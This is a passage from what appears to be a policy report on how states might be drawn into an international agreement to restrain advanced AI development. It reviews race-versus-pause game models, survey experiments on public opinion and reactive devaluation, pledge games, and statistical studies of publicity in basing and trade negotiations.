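Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, set out a simple condition for two powers deciding whether to enter an agreement. (The guarantees in the title are devices built into AI chips that could prove how the chips have been used.) Keeping the existing balance of power under an agreement is worth 1 to each side. Let *v* be the value of winning the race, *d* the probability that a race ends in catastrophe, and *p* a state's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. A state gains by joining if

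*v* × (1 − *d*) × *p* < 1.

Aarne and Petrie took 1.5 as a reasonable value for winning and 10 per cent as a reasonable estimate of the risk of catastrophe. With these values, a state joins if its chance of winning is below about 74 per cent. A leader with an 80 per cent chance would get 1.08 by racing, so it stays out, while a laggard with a 20 per cent chance would get 0.27 and is eager to join. The leader would join if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above about 17 per cent. Above 33 per cent, it would join even if it were sure of winning.

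The laggard could also offer the leader a concession, as Aarne and Petrie suggested. In this example, the concession must be worth slightly more than 0.08 to the leader, and the laggard could give up as much as 0.73 without ending up worse off. The obstacle may be political, since a laggard that concedes publicly risks looking as though it has given in. Aarne and Petrie acknowledged that it is unrealistic to treat defeat as no better than catastrophe. States would probably rather lose to other humans than be destroyed by AI, which makes racing somewhat more attractive than the formula implies.

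Finke also expected governments' incentives at the time of entry to depend on the leader's advantage and on how strongly those governments believed in the risk, and estimated that the United States was about seven months ahead of China. A seven-month lead may be decisive if the race has one year left, but may matter little if it has ten.

### Slowing down, racing harder or forming another group

Researchers disagree about whether a rival would slow down if it believed that others would. Abraham and colleagues found that countries are likely to speed up when the gains from being first exceed the perceived risks. In a prisoner's dilemma of that kind, a believable promise of restraint by others does not slow the rival down. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argued that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer mutual restraint but fears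 being the only one to practise it. If they are right, a believable announcement could be enough to make a rival slow down.

The model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) allows for both possibilities. Two states each choose to pause or to race. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, which would harm both states. Each state's choice depends largely on how bad it thinks losing control would be, relative to the value of winning safely, which is set at 1. The thresholds below come from the paper's formulas and assume that the winner takes everything and that there is little uncertainty about the technology. The chances of winning are for cases where both states make the same choice.

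| State's position | Pauses if the rival pauses and the cost of catastrophe is above | Pauses even if the rival races when the cost is above |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Leader, 90% chance of winning | 0 | 1.0 |
| Laggard, 10% chance of winning | 3.7 | 16.8 |

Suppose catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good. An evenly matched rival will pause if it believes that the members of a new pact will pause, and race if it doubts them, so announcing the pact can determine what it does. A distant laggard will race whatever it believes. If the leader pauses, the laggard's chance of winning rises from 10 to about 33 per cent, so the news gives it a reason to race harder. The leader's example would persuade it to stop only if it considered catastrophe more than 3.7 times as bad as winning is good.

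The terms of the pact can lower these thresholds. If members promised to share the benefits of advanced AI, and this cut the advantage of winning by 30 per cent, the cost at which an evenly matched rival would pause alongside them would fall from about 1.6 to about 0.8. This works only if the rival believes the promise.

The announcement itself may also persuade a doubtful rival that superintelligence is achievable, since governments seldom agree to limit a technology they regard as impossible. In Roussel and colleagues' model, greater certainty encourages racing. With twice as much uncertainty, the evenly matched state's threshold would be about 0.8, so removing its doubts could double the fear needed to make it pause. Details of the members' computing could have a similar effect, because a state that had thought itself level with the members but learned it was far behind would move from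 the first row of the table to the last. But if the members published convincing evidence of danger, they would raise the rival's estimate of the cost of catastrophe and make it more willing to pause.

A laggard can gain only so much by racing alone, because much of its progress may come from copying the leader. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled a follower six months behind that initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from copying. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy and needs twelve months to catch up. Members could therefore begin a pause without the rival and leave accession open for most of a year. In Gan's illustrative scenario, a twelve-month pause by the leader alone reduces the probability of catastrophe from 80 to 29 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for a joint pause of the same length. A joint pause can last longer, and a two-year one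 reduces the probability to 7 per cent. These results depend heavily on the assumption that the danger ends when the first country reaches the most advanced stage. If the follower's programme remains dangerous after that, the probability after a two-year joint pause is 79 per cent.

A rival can also form its own group. In the ten-state example, suppose six states have joined the pact and the other four set up a club that shares computing on the same terms but requires no restraint. Each of the four gets 6 from the pact's restraint and 1.8 from its own partners, for a total of 7.8, which is more than the 7.1 it would get by joining the pact. Each pact member gets 5.5 and could get 7.4 by defecting to the rival club. If the rival's computing were worth only 0.1 per partner, each of the four would get 6.3 and would do better by joining the pact. The outcome depends largely on who can supply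 useful chips, which is the concern of Pax Silica, a supply-chain group led by the United States.

### Unequal states, unknown dangers and secret programmes

Advanced AI development is concentrated in a few countries, so the assumption of ten equal states is badly wrong. Suppose instead that restraint by each of two large states is worth 4 to everyone, and restraint by each of the other eight is worth 0.25. The total is still 10, but a treaty between the two large states provides 8 of it, while a treaty among the eight small ones provides only 2. The number of signatories is then a poor guide to whether the treaty will work. According to Grabisch and colleagues, earlier research on unequal countries found that large stable coalitions form only when they include countries that contribute little to the common good.

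Governments do not know their payoffs either. Roussel and colleagues assumed that both states know the cost of catastrophe and agree on it, but real governments disagree about how dangerous AI is. Fear of crossing a common threshold can help states coordinate if they know roughly where it is. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* explains that the free-rider problem returns when they do not. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, laboratory results suggest that uncertainty may have to fall to between 10 and 30 per cent of the threshold's value before groups act together. Nobody can say with that precision how capable an AI system must be before people lose control of it.

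The tipping models also assume that members comply with the agreement. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that countries may sign safety agreements while secretly continuing development through classified programmes or private companies. In the ten-state example, a member that did this would keep its access to shared computing and save 2.5, so a club benefit can attract states that do not intend to comply. A rival that expects this will not count every signatory as a real member, which makes the tipping point harder to reach.

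Monitoring can help if it costs each country no more than that country gains from the agreement. In Gan's example, a 32 per cent chance of catching a secret programme in time is enough to remove the incentive to start one, even though a state that cheated would succeed about two times in three. Monitoring becomes harder during a pause because computing power keeps growing, which lets a cheat catch up sooner. After two years, the follower would need 5.7 months to reach the leader's level instead of twelve. The agreement can hold for about 19 months at the assumed cost of monitoring and about 32 months at half that cost, but it cannot hold at all at twice the cost. Even when an agreement is feasible, both countries may race if each expects the other to. An announcement that named the members without explaining how they would be monitored would do little to change that expectation.

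## Experiments on voters, negotiators and group pledges

Theories of bargaining and coalitions assume that voters punish a leader who retreats or yields to a rival, and that cooperation spreads once others have begun to cooperate. Researchers can test such assumptions with survey experiments, in which they give each respondent one of several versions of a story at random and compare the answers. Random assignment avoids the distortion that arises when governments choose which negotiations to publicise. However, respondents are reacting to a fictional story and have nothing at stake.

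### Leaders who go back on their word

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence that voters punish empty threats. Tomz told more than a thousand American adults about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version the president stayed out, and in another the president threatened to drive the invaders back and then did nothing. The invasion succeeded either way, but disapproval of the president was 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat. Disapproval rose further if the president had escalated before backing down.

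A holdout's leader might vow to stay out of an AI agreement and then sign it. *Backing Out or Backing In?: Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* tests the closest military equivalent, a president who promises to stay out of a conflict and then sends troops. Respondents punished the president for this reversal, though less than for abandoning a threat. A hasty public refusal therefore probably makes it harder to join later, but the obstacle may be smaller than the one facing a sponsor that wants to soften its own demands.

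Military crises differ greatly from treaty negotiations, and voters seem more forgiving about trade. In *Promises or Policies?*, Chaudoin (2012) tested reactions to a leader who breaks a trade agreement and found that only people with no opinion on trade minded the inconsistency. This is compatible with Tomz's results if people judge a leader by consistency when they have no view of the policy itself, because few of Tomz's respondents can have had a settled opinion about an invented invasion.

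Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025 and found strong support in all of them for regulating AI. If Chaudoin is right, a government that dropped a public demand to sign an AI treaty would lose little support among voters who already wanted the treaty.

### Secret talks

Leaders who negotiate quietly avoid these penalties but may face others. Myrick (2023), in *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics*, asked US adults about security and economic agreements and randomly varied the government's reason for negotiating in secret. Respondents generally disliked secrecy. They were more tolerant of it if it protected sensitive information or made an agreement more likely, and less tolerant if the government wanted to avoid criticism at home.

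In a German experiment, an agreement was almost 16 per cent less likely to win public approval if negotiators had reached it without transparency than if they had reached the same terms openly. The effect held for both environmental and trade agreements.

Myrick's *Why So Secretive?* (2020) found only a weak preference for openness among Americans in three experiments on covert operations abroad. Secrecy seemed to lower support until respondents also learned how the operation had turned out, and then the outcome mattered far more than secrecy. They would support a successful covert operation even after it was exposed.

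The difference probably comes from what respondents knew about results. A new AI agreement has no results yet, so voters can judge it only by its text and by how governments negotiated it. The German finding is therefore probably the better guide to its first few months. A sponsor that keeps a draft private has one of the more acceptable reasons for secrecy, since talks on AI can involve military uses and chip security.

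### A rival's name on the proposal

Early publicity usually tells outsiders who wrote a proposal, and this alone can change what they think of it. *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross, 1995) describes a 1980s survey in which Ross, Constance Stillinger and colleagues asked American passers-by about a plan for deep cuts in both superpowers' nuclear arsenals. When the interviewers attributed the plan to President Reagan, 90 per cent thought it was even-handed or favoured the United States. The share was 80 per cent when they attributed it to unnamed strategy experts, and 44 per cent when they attributed it to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

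Ross also reported that people can value an offer less simply because somebody has made it. When students at Stanford were demanding that the university sell its investments in companies operating in South Africa, the researchers asked them to compare two compromise plans. The students thought less of whichever plan they believed the university was about to adopt. A holdout may react the same way to an announced AI treaty and prefer an alternative that nobody has offered.

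Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) ran three studies of this tendency among Israelis, reported in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*. Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli peace plan less favourably when they believed that Palestinians had written it. Both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought it came from the other side. Jewish hawks, but not doves, also thought that a proposal from Israel's own dovish government was relatively bad for their people and relatively good for their adversaries. People can thus judge a proposal less favourably because a domestic opponent made it, which matters if a treaty needs votes from more than one party.

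The third study explored whether people interpret the same terms differently depending on who wrote them. If they do, a vague draft is more likely to be distrusted than a precise one, because suspicious readers can assume the worst about whatever it leaves open. This complicates Schelling's advice that vague wording helps an opponent accept a concession. Vague wording may make the text easier for leaders to defend but also worry the citizens they need to convince.

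*Preferring balanced vs. advantageous peace agreements* (2010) explains that people who are unsure what a proposal is worth can reasonably treat an adversary's support for it as a warning. On that view, a holdout's doubts should shrink if its own experts can examine the terms. That may be easier with a published draft than with a minister's remarks to reporters.

Survey evidence on international governance also supports choosing the sponsor carefully. For *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, Gallego, Kuo and Raviv showed pairs of proposed AI agreements to 45,135 adults in the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan and India in mid-2024. They randomly varied features of the proposals, including who led the drafting, and asked people which proposal in each pair they preferred. Across the six countries, respondents preferred drafting led by the United Nations.

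In an experiment in Brazil and France, Arias and Hulvey (2024) found that Chinese leadership of the UN improved China's reputation but lowered the UN's legitimacy. American leadership of international organisations also lowered their legitimacy. People in third countries apparently dislike control by either power, so a superpower that wants other countries to sign an AI agreement may do better to let someone else announce it.

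### Criticism from abroad

A sponsor can publicise a holdout's refusal rather than an offer, hoping that embarrassment will change the holdout's mind. The closest evidence concerns the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate accord under which each country sets its own non-binding goals. Tingley and Tomz ran experiments with national samples of Americans for *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance* and found that criticism by foreign countries increased support for honouring the agreement. The criticism worked better against a government that had kept some of its promises than against one that had done nothing. Governments could also weaken its effect by answering back.

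Shaming will probably have less effect on an AI holdout than on a member that breaks its promises, because the holdout has made no promise that critics can hold it to. Shaming a holdout also has less public support. Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, found that many citizens would shame polluting countries in international forums and impose economic sanctions on them, especially if the polluter was violating a treaty.

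These results may not apply to Chinese citizens who hear a demand from Washington. In parallel surveys in China and the United States, reported in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance* (Li, 2026), each public trusted its own government most on AI governance and the rival government least, with the European Union, technology firms and research institutes in between. This suggests that Chinese citizens would be more receptive to the same appeal from almost anyone else. It does not prove that American criticism hardens Chinese opinion, since people can distrust a messenger and still agree with the message. Li also found that people who thought AI benefited society and who supported international cooperation trusted a wide range of actors more, including the rival government.

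### When other countries join

Coalition theory predicts that outsiders will sometimes join because others have, but most voters say their country should act on climate change whatever other countries do. Tingley and Tomz analysed a World Bank poll taken in 16 countries before the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference. On average, 86 per cent of respondents thought their country should act whether or not the others reached an agreement, and only 8 per cent wanted it to act only if they did. In China, 96 per cent favoured action in both cases.

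The poll asked whether countries had a "responsibility" to act, which may have encouraged people to give answers that sounded virtuous. But a German Marshall Fund poll in 13 countries used more even-handed wording, and 79 per cent of respondents still wanted to do as much as possible even if others did less.

Tingley and Tomz then asked 708 Americans what the United States should do in each of five situations, from a large increase in other countries' use of fossil fuels to a large decrease. They scored the answers from −100, for a large American increase, to 100, for a large American cut. The average was 53 when other countries kept their use steady and about the same when they increased it. It was 64 when they cut their use slightly and above 70 when they cut it a lot.

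| Change in other countries' fossil fuel use | Wanted the US to conserve more | Wanted the US to conserve less | Did not change their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| From steady to a small cut | 22% | 3% | 75% |
| From a small cut to a large cut | 18% | 5% | 77% |
| From steady to a small increase | 9% | 7% | 83% |
| From a small increase to a large one | 10% | 8% | 83% |

Across all five situations, 55 per cent of respondents gave the same answer every time. About 23 per cent consistently followed other countries' example, and 5 per cent consistently did the opposite, often because they wanted to make up for others' failures or saw a chance to free ride. The sample came from an online marketplace for small paid tasks and had twice as many Democrats as Republicans, but the pattern was much the same in both parties.

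This asymmetry is encouraging for a sponsor, because a minority of voters are won over when they hear that others are acting, and hardly any are lost when they hear that others are doing harm. The result need not contradict the prediction that one or two public refusals can make a coalition collapse. That prediction concerns governments that count members and weigh costs, whereas most of these voters were expressing a view about what was right. A government that wanted to stay out could still use the refusals as an excuse.

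In *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement*, Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer surveyed 3,000 people in China and 3,007 in the United States, randomly varying what they told respondents about other countries' actions. People in both countries had strong preferences about how much other countries should contribute, but learning that others had failed to meet their commitments did little to weaken support for the agreement.

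The past actions of a voter's own government may matter more. In American experiments reported in *International commitments and domestic opinion* (Tingley and Tomz, 2020), support for policies to control emissions was much higher in scenarios where the United States had joined the Paris Agreement, even though the agreement's targets are voluntary. A leader who joins an agreement without strong public support may therefore gain some of it afterwards.

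### AI agreements and the rival's part in them

Climate change is an imperfect guide to AI, because a country that keeps burning coal does not gain a military advantage over countries that stop. Voters might therefore care much more about whether a rival joins an AI agreement than a climate agreement. Recent AI experiments test this only indirectly.

Gallego and colleagues varied the number of countries in each proposed agreement from 40 to 160. Respondents preferred broad participation more strongly than any other feature, and they also liked some forms of enforcement. This is the best evidence that a large membership makes an AI agreement more attractive to the public. However, respondents did not learn which countries were included, and an agreement among 160 countries could still leave out the United States or China.

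Lundgren and Tallberg varied whether proposed AI regulation was national or international, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether it favoured safety or innovation. The last of these had by far the largest effect, with people 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that favoured safety. The preference for international rules was about a quarter as large, and was stronger for military AI than for AI in policing or the workplace.

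Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom favoured international rules, but those in the United States and China, where an agreement would most need support, did not. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. Publicity that presents a treaty as a safety measure should therefore appeal to more Americans than publicity that celebrates international cooperation. In China, even the preference for safety fell just short of statistical significance.

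People are more likely to support developing weapons when they hear that a rival is doing so. In a survey by Brookings, a Washington research institute, 30 per cent of adult internet users thought that AI technologies should be developed for warfare, but 45 per cent thought the United States should do so if its adversaries already were. *AI on the Battlefield?* reports a more recent experiment with 2,500 Americans. Learning that rivals or allies were already developing lethal autonomous weapons raised support for such weapons, but foreign competition did not affect support for global cooperation to limit them. Voters can apparently want both to match a rival and to restrain it, so a report that China was racing ahead would make it harder for an American president to stop unilaterally but would not necessarily turn voters against a joint limit.

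*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from a 2019 report on American attitudes, describes an experiment in which most messages about an AI arms race barely changed people's preferences. One message, however, reduced agreement with greater military investment in AI by 27 per cent and made respondents more likely to see that investment as incompatible with cooperating with China.

Recent American polls suggest that people can worry about China and still support restraint on AI. In April 2026, a majority of voters preferred stricter AI rules even if that might mean ceding the lead, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) found that Americans rated US dominance in AI as very important but still preferred multinational oversight and public-private partnerships.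 In 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation polled 1,202 adults and found that majorities in both parties supported a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons.

A more direct test would be to tell some Americans that China had signed an AI treaty and others that it had refused, and to tell Chinese respondents the same about the United States. None of these surveys did that, so they don't show whether most Americans would still favour restraint after a televised Chinese refusal.

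### Pledges with money at stake

In laboratory games, unlike in surveys, people's choices affect how much money they take home. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change in a public goods game*, divided 240 German students into groups of six and gave them money that they could keep or pay into a common fund. If a group's fund fell short of a known target after ten rounds, its members had a 50 per cent chance of losing whatever they had kept. In some groups, members could announce how much they intended to contribute, but these pledges were not binding.

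When members started with equal wealth, five of ten groups reached the target without announcements and seven of ten with them. When some members started richer, the number rose from two without announcements to six with them. Each condition had only ten groups, so the smaller difference could easily be chance. Still, non-binding announcements seem to help people coordinate when everybody knows how much the group needs.

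Pledges help much less when nobody knows how much the group must contribute. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, had groups of ten make proposals and pledges before contributing towards a threshold that would avert a loss. Most groups succeeded when they knew the threshold was 150 units. When they knew only that it lay between 100 and 200, cooperation collapsed. Players still proposed ambitious totals, but they pledged less than their proposals required and contributed less than they had pledged. Governments negotiating limits on AI are closer to the second situation, so the pledges they announce at a summit may be a poor guide to what they will do.

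In *An experimental investigation into 'pledge and review' in climate negotiations* (2016), Barrett and Dannenberg let players in some groups review one another's pledges and contributions. The review led them to set higher targets and pledge more, but it had little effect on how much they contributed. A sponsor that publicises pledges before a summit could therefore get more ambitious pledges without more restraint.

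Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, studied binding commitments instead. Players in groups of four first decided whether to join an organisation. Those who joined then voted on whether to make full contributions compulsory for themselves, and the rule took effect only if they all agreed. An organisation with three members could leave all three better off than having none, even though the fourth player would benefit without having to contribute. Players often voted such organisations down anyway, and most of the organisations they did set up included all four players.

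This result fits badly with the climate polls, in which large majorities wanted to act regardless of what others did. That is probably because answering a poll costs nothing, whereas the students were giving up their own money while someone else kept theirs. If governments resent free riders as the students did, a conspicuous holdout could lead some existing members to leave an announced AI agreement.

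### From respondents to governments

Officials may differ less from voters than people assume. Kertzer (2022), in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and ordinary citizens, and found that political scientists had exaggerated the differences between them. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, respondents with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs were less insistent on safety than others, but did not differ significantly on national versus international rules. Diplomats are thus unlikely to be immune to reactive devaluation, although they have more time than a passer-by to study a proposal.

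The students' games resemble negotiations between states in some respects, including that no outside authority can force players to join. But each student decided alone, and the game was over within an hour or two. A government has to satisfy a legislature, ministries and companies, and unlike the students it has a bargaining reputation to protect.

Voters affect treaties only through their governments, and their influence varies by country. Gallego and colleagues thought public opinion might matter less than other factors but could still constrain governments, particularly where distrust and nationalism are growing. In a democracy, a change of a few percentage points in public opinion could decide a close ratification vote. China's leadership has more control over what the public hears about a foreign proposal, and therefore over whether the public reacts.

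## Statistical studies of many negotiations

Unlike experiments, records of real negotiations show what governments did when their own security or trade was at stake, but nobody chose at random which negotiations became public. Most datasets also contain only talks that succeeded, so researchers can compare the terms of the agreements but cannot tell whether publicity helped or hindered the signing. *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast 2012) is an exception. It uses data on European alliance negotiations from 1860 to 1945, including those that failed, to test whether bargaining over several issues at once made agreement more likely.

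### Foreign audiences in US basing talks

*The sound of silence* (Brown, 2014) studied talks in which the United States sought to station forces on foreign territory. The host countries were the holdouts.

*The sound of silence* argues that when governments keep talks secret, they are often hiding them mainly from a third state, such as a rival that might retaliate or a partner that might ask for the same terms. In 1952, for example, Ethiopia's foreign minister asked the United States to keep their talks secret, because otherwise "many European bees will want an equal right to sip the Ethiopian honey". Bargaining theorists usually assume instead that a government hides its talks from its own citizens or its limits from the other negotiator.

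*The Sound of Silence* (Brown, 2012), the dissertation behind the article, gives a fuller account. It covers 218 rounds of talks and 59 agreements between 1939 and 1971, using mainly declassified US records. For each round, Brown recorded whether officials on each side had acknowledged the talks before or during them, even if they did not reveal the subject. He estimated the two governments' decisions together because governments often coordinate what they tell the public.

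The table gives his five hypotheses, the third of which has two parts, and the estimated chance that each government went public.

| Circumstance | Brown's expectation | US goes public | Host goes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical round | | 51% | 34% |
| 1. Both states are great powers | Less publicity, because more states are watching and a great power that hosts foreign troops may seem to be in decline | 27% | 9% |
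| 2. The US recently defeated the host, or once occupied or ruled it | More publicity, because the US can use the terms as a precedent | Over 99% | 95% |
| 3a. The host territory borders a US adversary | Less publicity, to avoid provoking the adversary | 5% | 12% |
| 3b. The US is at war | Less publicity, for the same reason | 12% or 28% | 13% |
| 4. The host is at war | More publicity, to show the enemy that help is coming | 81% | 60% |
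| 5. Either state is publicly neutral | Less publicity, because news of the talks invites retaliation or imitation | 11% | 6% |

All the effects ran in the expected direction and were statistically significant, though the one for great powers was only marginally so for the United States. (The dissertation's figures for the United States at war conflict. It lists a probability of 12 per cent but reports a fall that would leave 28 per cent.)

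These results are good evidence that governments consider foreign audiences, but weaker evidence that foreign audiences matter more than domestic ones, because some of the domestic factors Brown controlled for had effects at least as large. If newspapers had reported on possible bases in the previous three months, the chance of an official acknowledgement rose to 95 per cent for the United States and 88 per cent for the host. Both governments were far less likely to go public when the host's leader depended on broad political support, but more likely when a legislature or similar body constrained that leader. These two effects partly cancel out in the many democracies that have both features. Elections made no detectable difference.

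Foreign audiences also make it harder to compare public and quiet talks. If governments conceal the talks that a rival is most likely to disrupt, quiet talks will include many of the hardest cases. If they announce talks when they need to deter an enemy, public talks will include many in which the host badly wants a deal. Either practice would make publicity look more helpful than it is.

### What happened after hosts went public

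Brown also tested what happened once a host had acknowledged the talks. He expected other states to respond with protests and propaganda. The host's ministers would then have to answer in public, which would commit them to their demands. Accepting the bases would also become more dangerous, so the host would need better terms to justify the risk. The United States would know this and offer more.

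| Outcome in a later round | Host had not acknowledged an earlier round | Host had acknowledged one |
|---|---|---|
| US makes a concession | 51% | 71% |
| Host makes a concession | 89% | 73% |
| The two sides sign an agreement | 17.5% | 8.2% |

The host therefore got more concessions from the United States, but the chance of an agreement in any one round roughly halved. If these chances stayed the same from round to round, three quiet rounds would produce an agreement about 44 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent if the host acknowledged the first round.

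This is the most direct statistical evidence that publicity can harden a holdout, but Brown's measure of publicity has a serious weakness. He counted only acknowledgements of earlier rounds, to ensure that the publicity came before the bargaining it was supposed to affect. A first round therefore always counts as unpublicised, even if the host announced it. Suppose hosts announce 20 sets of talks, of which ten succeed in the first round and two more in the second. Twelve of the 20 publicised talks have succeeded, but Brown's measure shows only two successes in ten publicised rounds and counts the other ten successes as unpublicised. Brown acknowledged that this coding introduced a small bias but considered it the least bad option. He also controlled for the number of earlier rounds, which may remove some of the distortion.

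Selection is another difficulty. Brown checked whether the American choice of which countries to approach had skewed the results by adding 405 twelve-month periods in which the United States could have proposed talks to a territory but did not. He found no sign that it had. This check does not cover the host's choice to go public. A host that already meant to bargain hard may have announced the talks to strengthen its hand, so its stubbornness would have partly caused the publicity.

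It is also unclear whose publicity mattered. Brown measured the effect of acknowledgements by the host, whereas it is usually the sponsor that publicises an AI agreement. The host's decision was closely correlated with the American government's, so a host's acknowledgement often came with an American one. The result may therefore apply to publicity by a sponsor too, but only by analogy.

Unconfirmed press reports, which leave a government able to deny that it is negotiating, had weaker effects than official acknowledgement. When newspapers reported on the bases and neither government confirmed the story, the host's chance of making a concession fell from 89 to 74 per cent, a difference that was only marginally significant. The reports had no detectable effect on American concessions or on the chance of an agreement.

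Brown's comparison of Denmark and Norway illustrates the difference. In late 1951, Danish officials privately concluded that American aircraft based in Denmark would best guarantee the country's defence, and recommended keeping the talks secret. The foreign minister, Ole Bjørn Kraft, told the US ambassador in January 1952 that he expected no serious opposition. In May, five months before the talks began, Kraft started campaigning publicly for the bases. *Pravda* attacked the plan in July, the Soviet Union formally protested in October, and Sweden and Finland pressed Denmark to refuse. By December, Denmark wanted command of the aircraft and a veto over their use elsewhere. The Americans would compromise on command but refused the veto, partly because other host countries would want one too, and the talks collapsed in 1953.

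Norway had begun similar talks in August 1951 and kept them secret. When the Soviet Union accused it of preparing bases for NATO, Norway replied that its policy had not changed. Its defence minister soon set aside a demand that the agreement cover Norway's own defence. In May 1952, an American newspaper speculated that US forces might be stationed in Norway, but neither government confirmed the story. The talks ended in an agreement.

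Denmark's recorded position was more flexible before the publicity than afterwards. But from the start, Denmark had wanted aircraft to defend its own territory, while American planners also wanted them to escort bombers to the Soviet Union. That disagreement would probably have caused trouble in private as well. Norway succeeded, but its ministers had to keep telling their own public that nothing had changed.

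### Leaks from trade talks

*The Causes and Effects of Leaks in International Negotiations* (Castle and Pelc, 2019) presents the first dataset of leaked trade texts, covering 120 leaks between 2006 and 2015. Most leakers appeared to be trying to claw back commitments governments had already made, rather than push governments into more ambitious ones. Leaks became more common over the period and clustered around new kinds of legal provision.

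Most of the leaks appeared to come from the European Union. They were also more common when the average EU party was more opposed to economic liberalisation, which fits the idea that leakers were trying to rally domestic opponents. This correlation cannot identify who leaked a particular document, and it would also arise if journalists were keener to obtain and print trade texts when trade was controversial.

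Castle and Pelc examined officials' internal messages and press coverage after one leak from talks between Canada and the EU. The same text received more negative coverage when it was leaked than when governments released it. Because the text was identical, the difference can't be due to leakers choosing the worst clauses. Timing may still explain some of it, because the text was no longer new when governments released it, and critics may have lost interest.

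The Canadian deal was contentious regardless of the leak. According to *Industry Canada to Foreign Affairs After CETA Leaks* (Geist, 2016), the two sides announced a deal in October 2013 while still negotiating the text. By July 2014 it was in jeopardy, after reports of European concerns about its provisions on settling disputes between investors and states. A leak from less controversial talks might have attracted little attention.

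These findings apply directly to holdouts taking part in negotiations, but only by analogy to those outside them. Hostile coverage also may not change a government's position, since the government can ignore the press or use the criticism to demand better terms. Even so, if leakers are drawn to new kinds of legal provision, a draft AI treaty would be an obvious target, since few of its clauses would have a precedent.

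### Open doors in the EU Council

The Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states bargain over EU laws, traditionally met in private, so it seems a good place to test whether negotiators take harder positions when outsiders can watch. Stasavage's *Open-Door or Closed-Door?* (2004) uses the dispute over making the Council's deliberations public, and eighteenth-century disputes about publicity in national parliaments, to support a model in which negotiators posture for their audience. This historical evidence can show who wanted openness and what they expected from it, but it does not estimate how far ministers' positions moved once people could watch.

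A stronger test would compare similar laws negotiated under different rules. The Lisbon Treaty, which took effect in 2009, requires the Council to meet in public when it deliberates and votes on draft laws. The rule covers all such laws, so ministers could not choose openness only for the easy ones. But the treaty also strengthened the European Parliament and changed the Council's voting rules, so a simple comparison of positions before and after 2009 could not separate the effect of openness from the effects of those changes. National officials also continued to prepare the meetings in private. If ministers made tougher speeches in public while their officials struck the same deals as before, a study of the speeches would overstate how much positions had hardened.

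Evidence from trade disputes is consistent with Stasavage's model. Kucik and Pelc (2015), in *Measuring the Cost of Privacy*, noted that states seem more likely to settle when they negotiate in private, and studied how private bargaining affects who gains and who loses. But at the World Trade Organization, governments must first consult in private and can ask for a formal ruling only if those talks fail. The disputes that reach the more public stage are therefore those that governments could not settle privately, and they would settle less often even if openness had no effect.

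Opposition can also lead negotiators to be more open. Heldt described how the proposed trade agreement between the EU and the United States met unprecedented opposition from campaigners, the media and members of the European Parliament. In November 2014, the European trade commissioner, Cecilia Malmström, responded by making the talks more transparent.

These findings apply to AI holdouts only by analogy. The Council's ministers represent members of the same union and meet repeatedly, so a minister who blocks one law may later need the others' votes for another. An outsider invited to join a single AI agreement has less reason to compromise.

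### How trade pacts and ratifications spread

Trade economists have studied outsiders more directly. When two countries cut tariffs on each other's goods, exporters in a third country lose sales and have a reason to lobby for an agreement of their own. *Are Free Trade Agreements Contagious?* (2012), by Richard Baldwin and Dany Jaimovich, measured how exposed each country was to agreements that its trading partners had made with others. Greater exposure made a country more likely to sign an agreement itself, even after controlling for other economic, political and geographical influences. *Interdependent Preferential Trade Agreement Memberships* (2008), by Peter Egger and Mario Larch, found that existing agreements made other pairs of countries more likely to join one or form their own, and that this effect weakened with distance.

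These studies help show whether an agreement affects what outsiders do, but not always whether it makes them join. Evidence of contagion also includes cases where an excluded country signs a deal with somebody else, which in AI might mean forming a rival group. The effect also depends on the agreement harming outsiders. A pact that gave its members preferential access to chips could produce the same reaction, but one that only restrained its members would not harm outsiders in this way.

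Selection affects these studies too, because neighbouring countries often liberalise at the same time for the same reasons. A regional recession or a change in economic thinking could produce a cluster of agreements that looks like contagion. Controls for geography and economic conditions reduce this problem but do not eliminate it.

Both studies concern agreements that states had already made, whereas governments usually announce trade talks years before they sign anything. Suppose two countries announce talks in 2000 and sign in 2003. Alarmed by the announcement, an excluded neighbour opens its own talks in 2001 and signs in 2004. In the data, the neighbour would appear to react to the signature, although it had opened talks two years earlier. If it had signed in 2002, it would seem not to have reacted at all. Announced talks that never produced an agreement would be missing, along with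 any outsiders that responded to them. The effect of a concluded pact is therefore a poor estimate of the effect of an announced one, and could be too high or too low.

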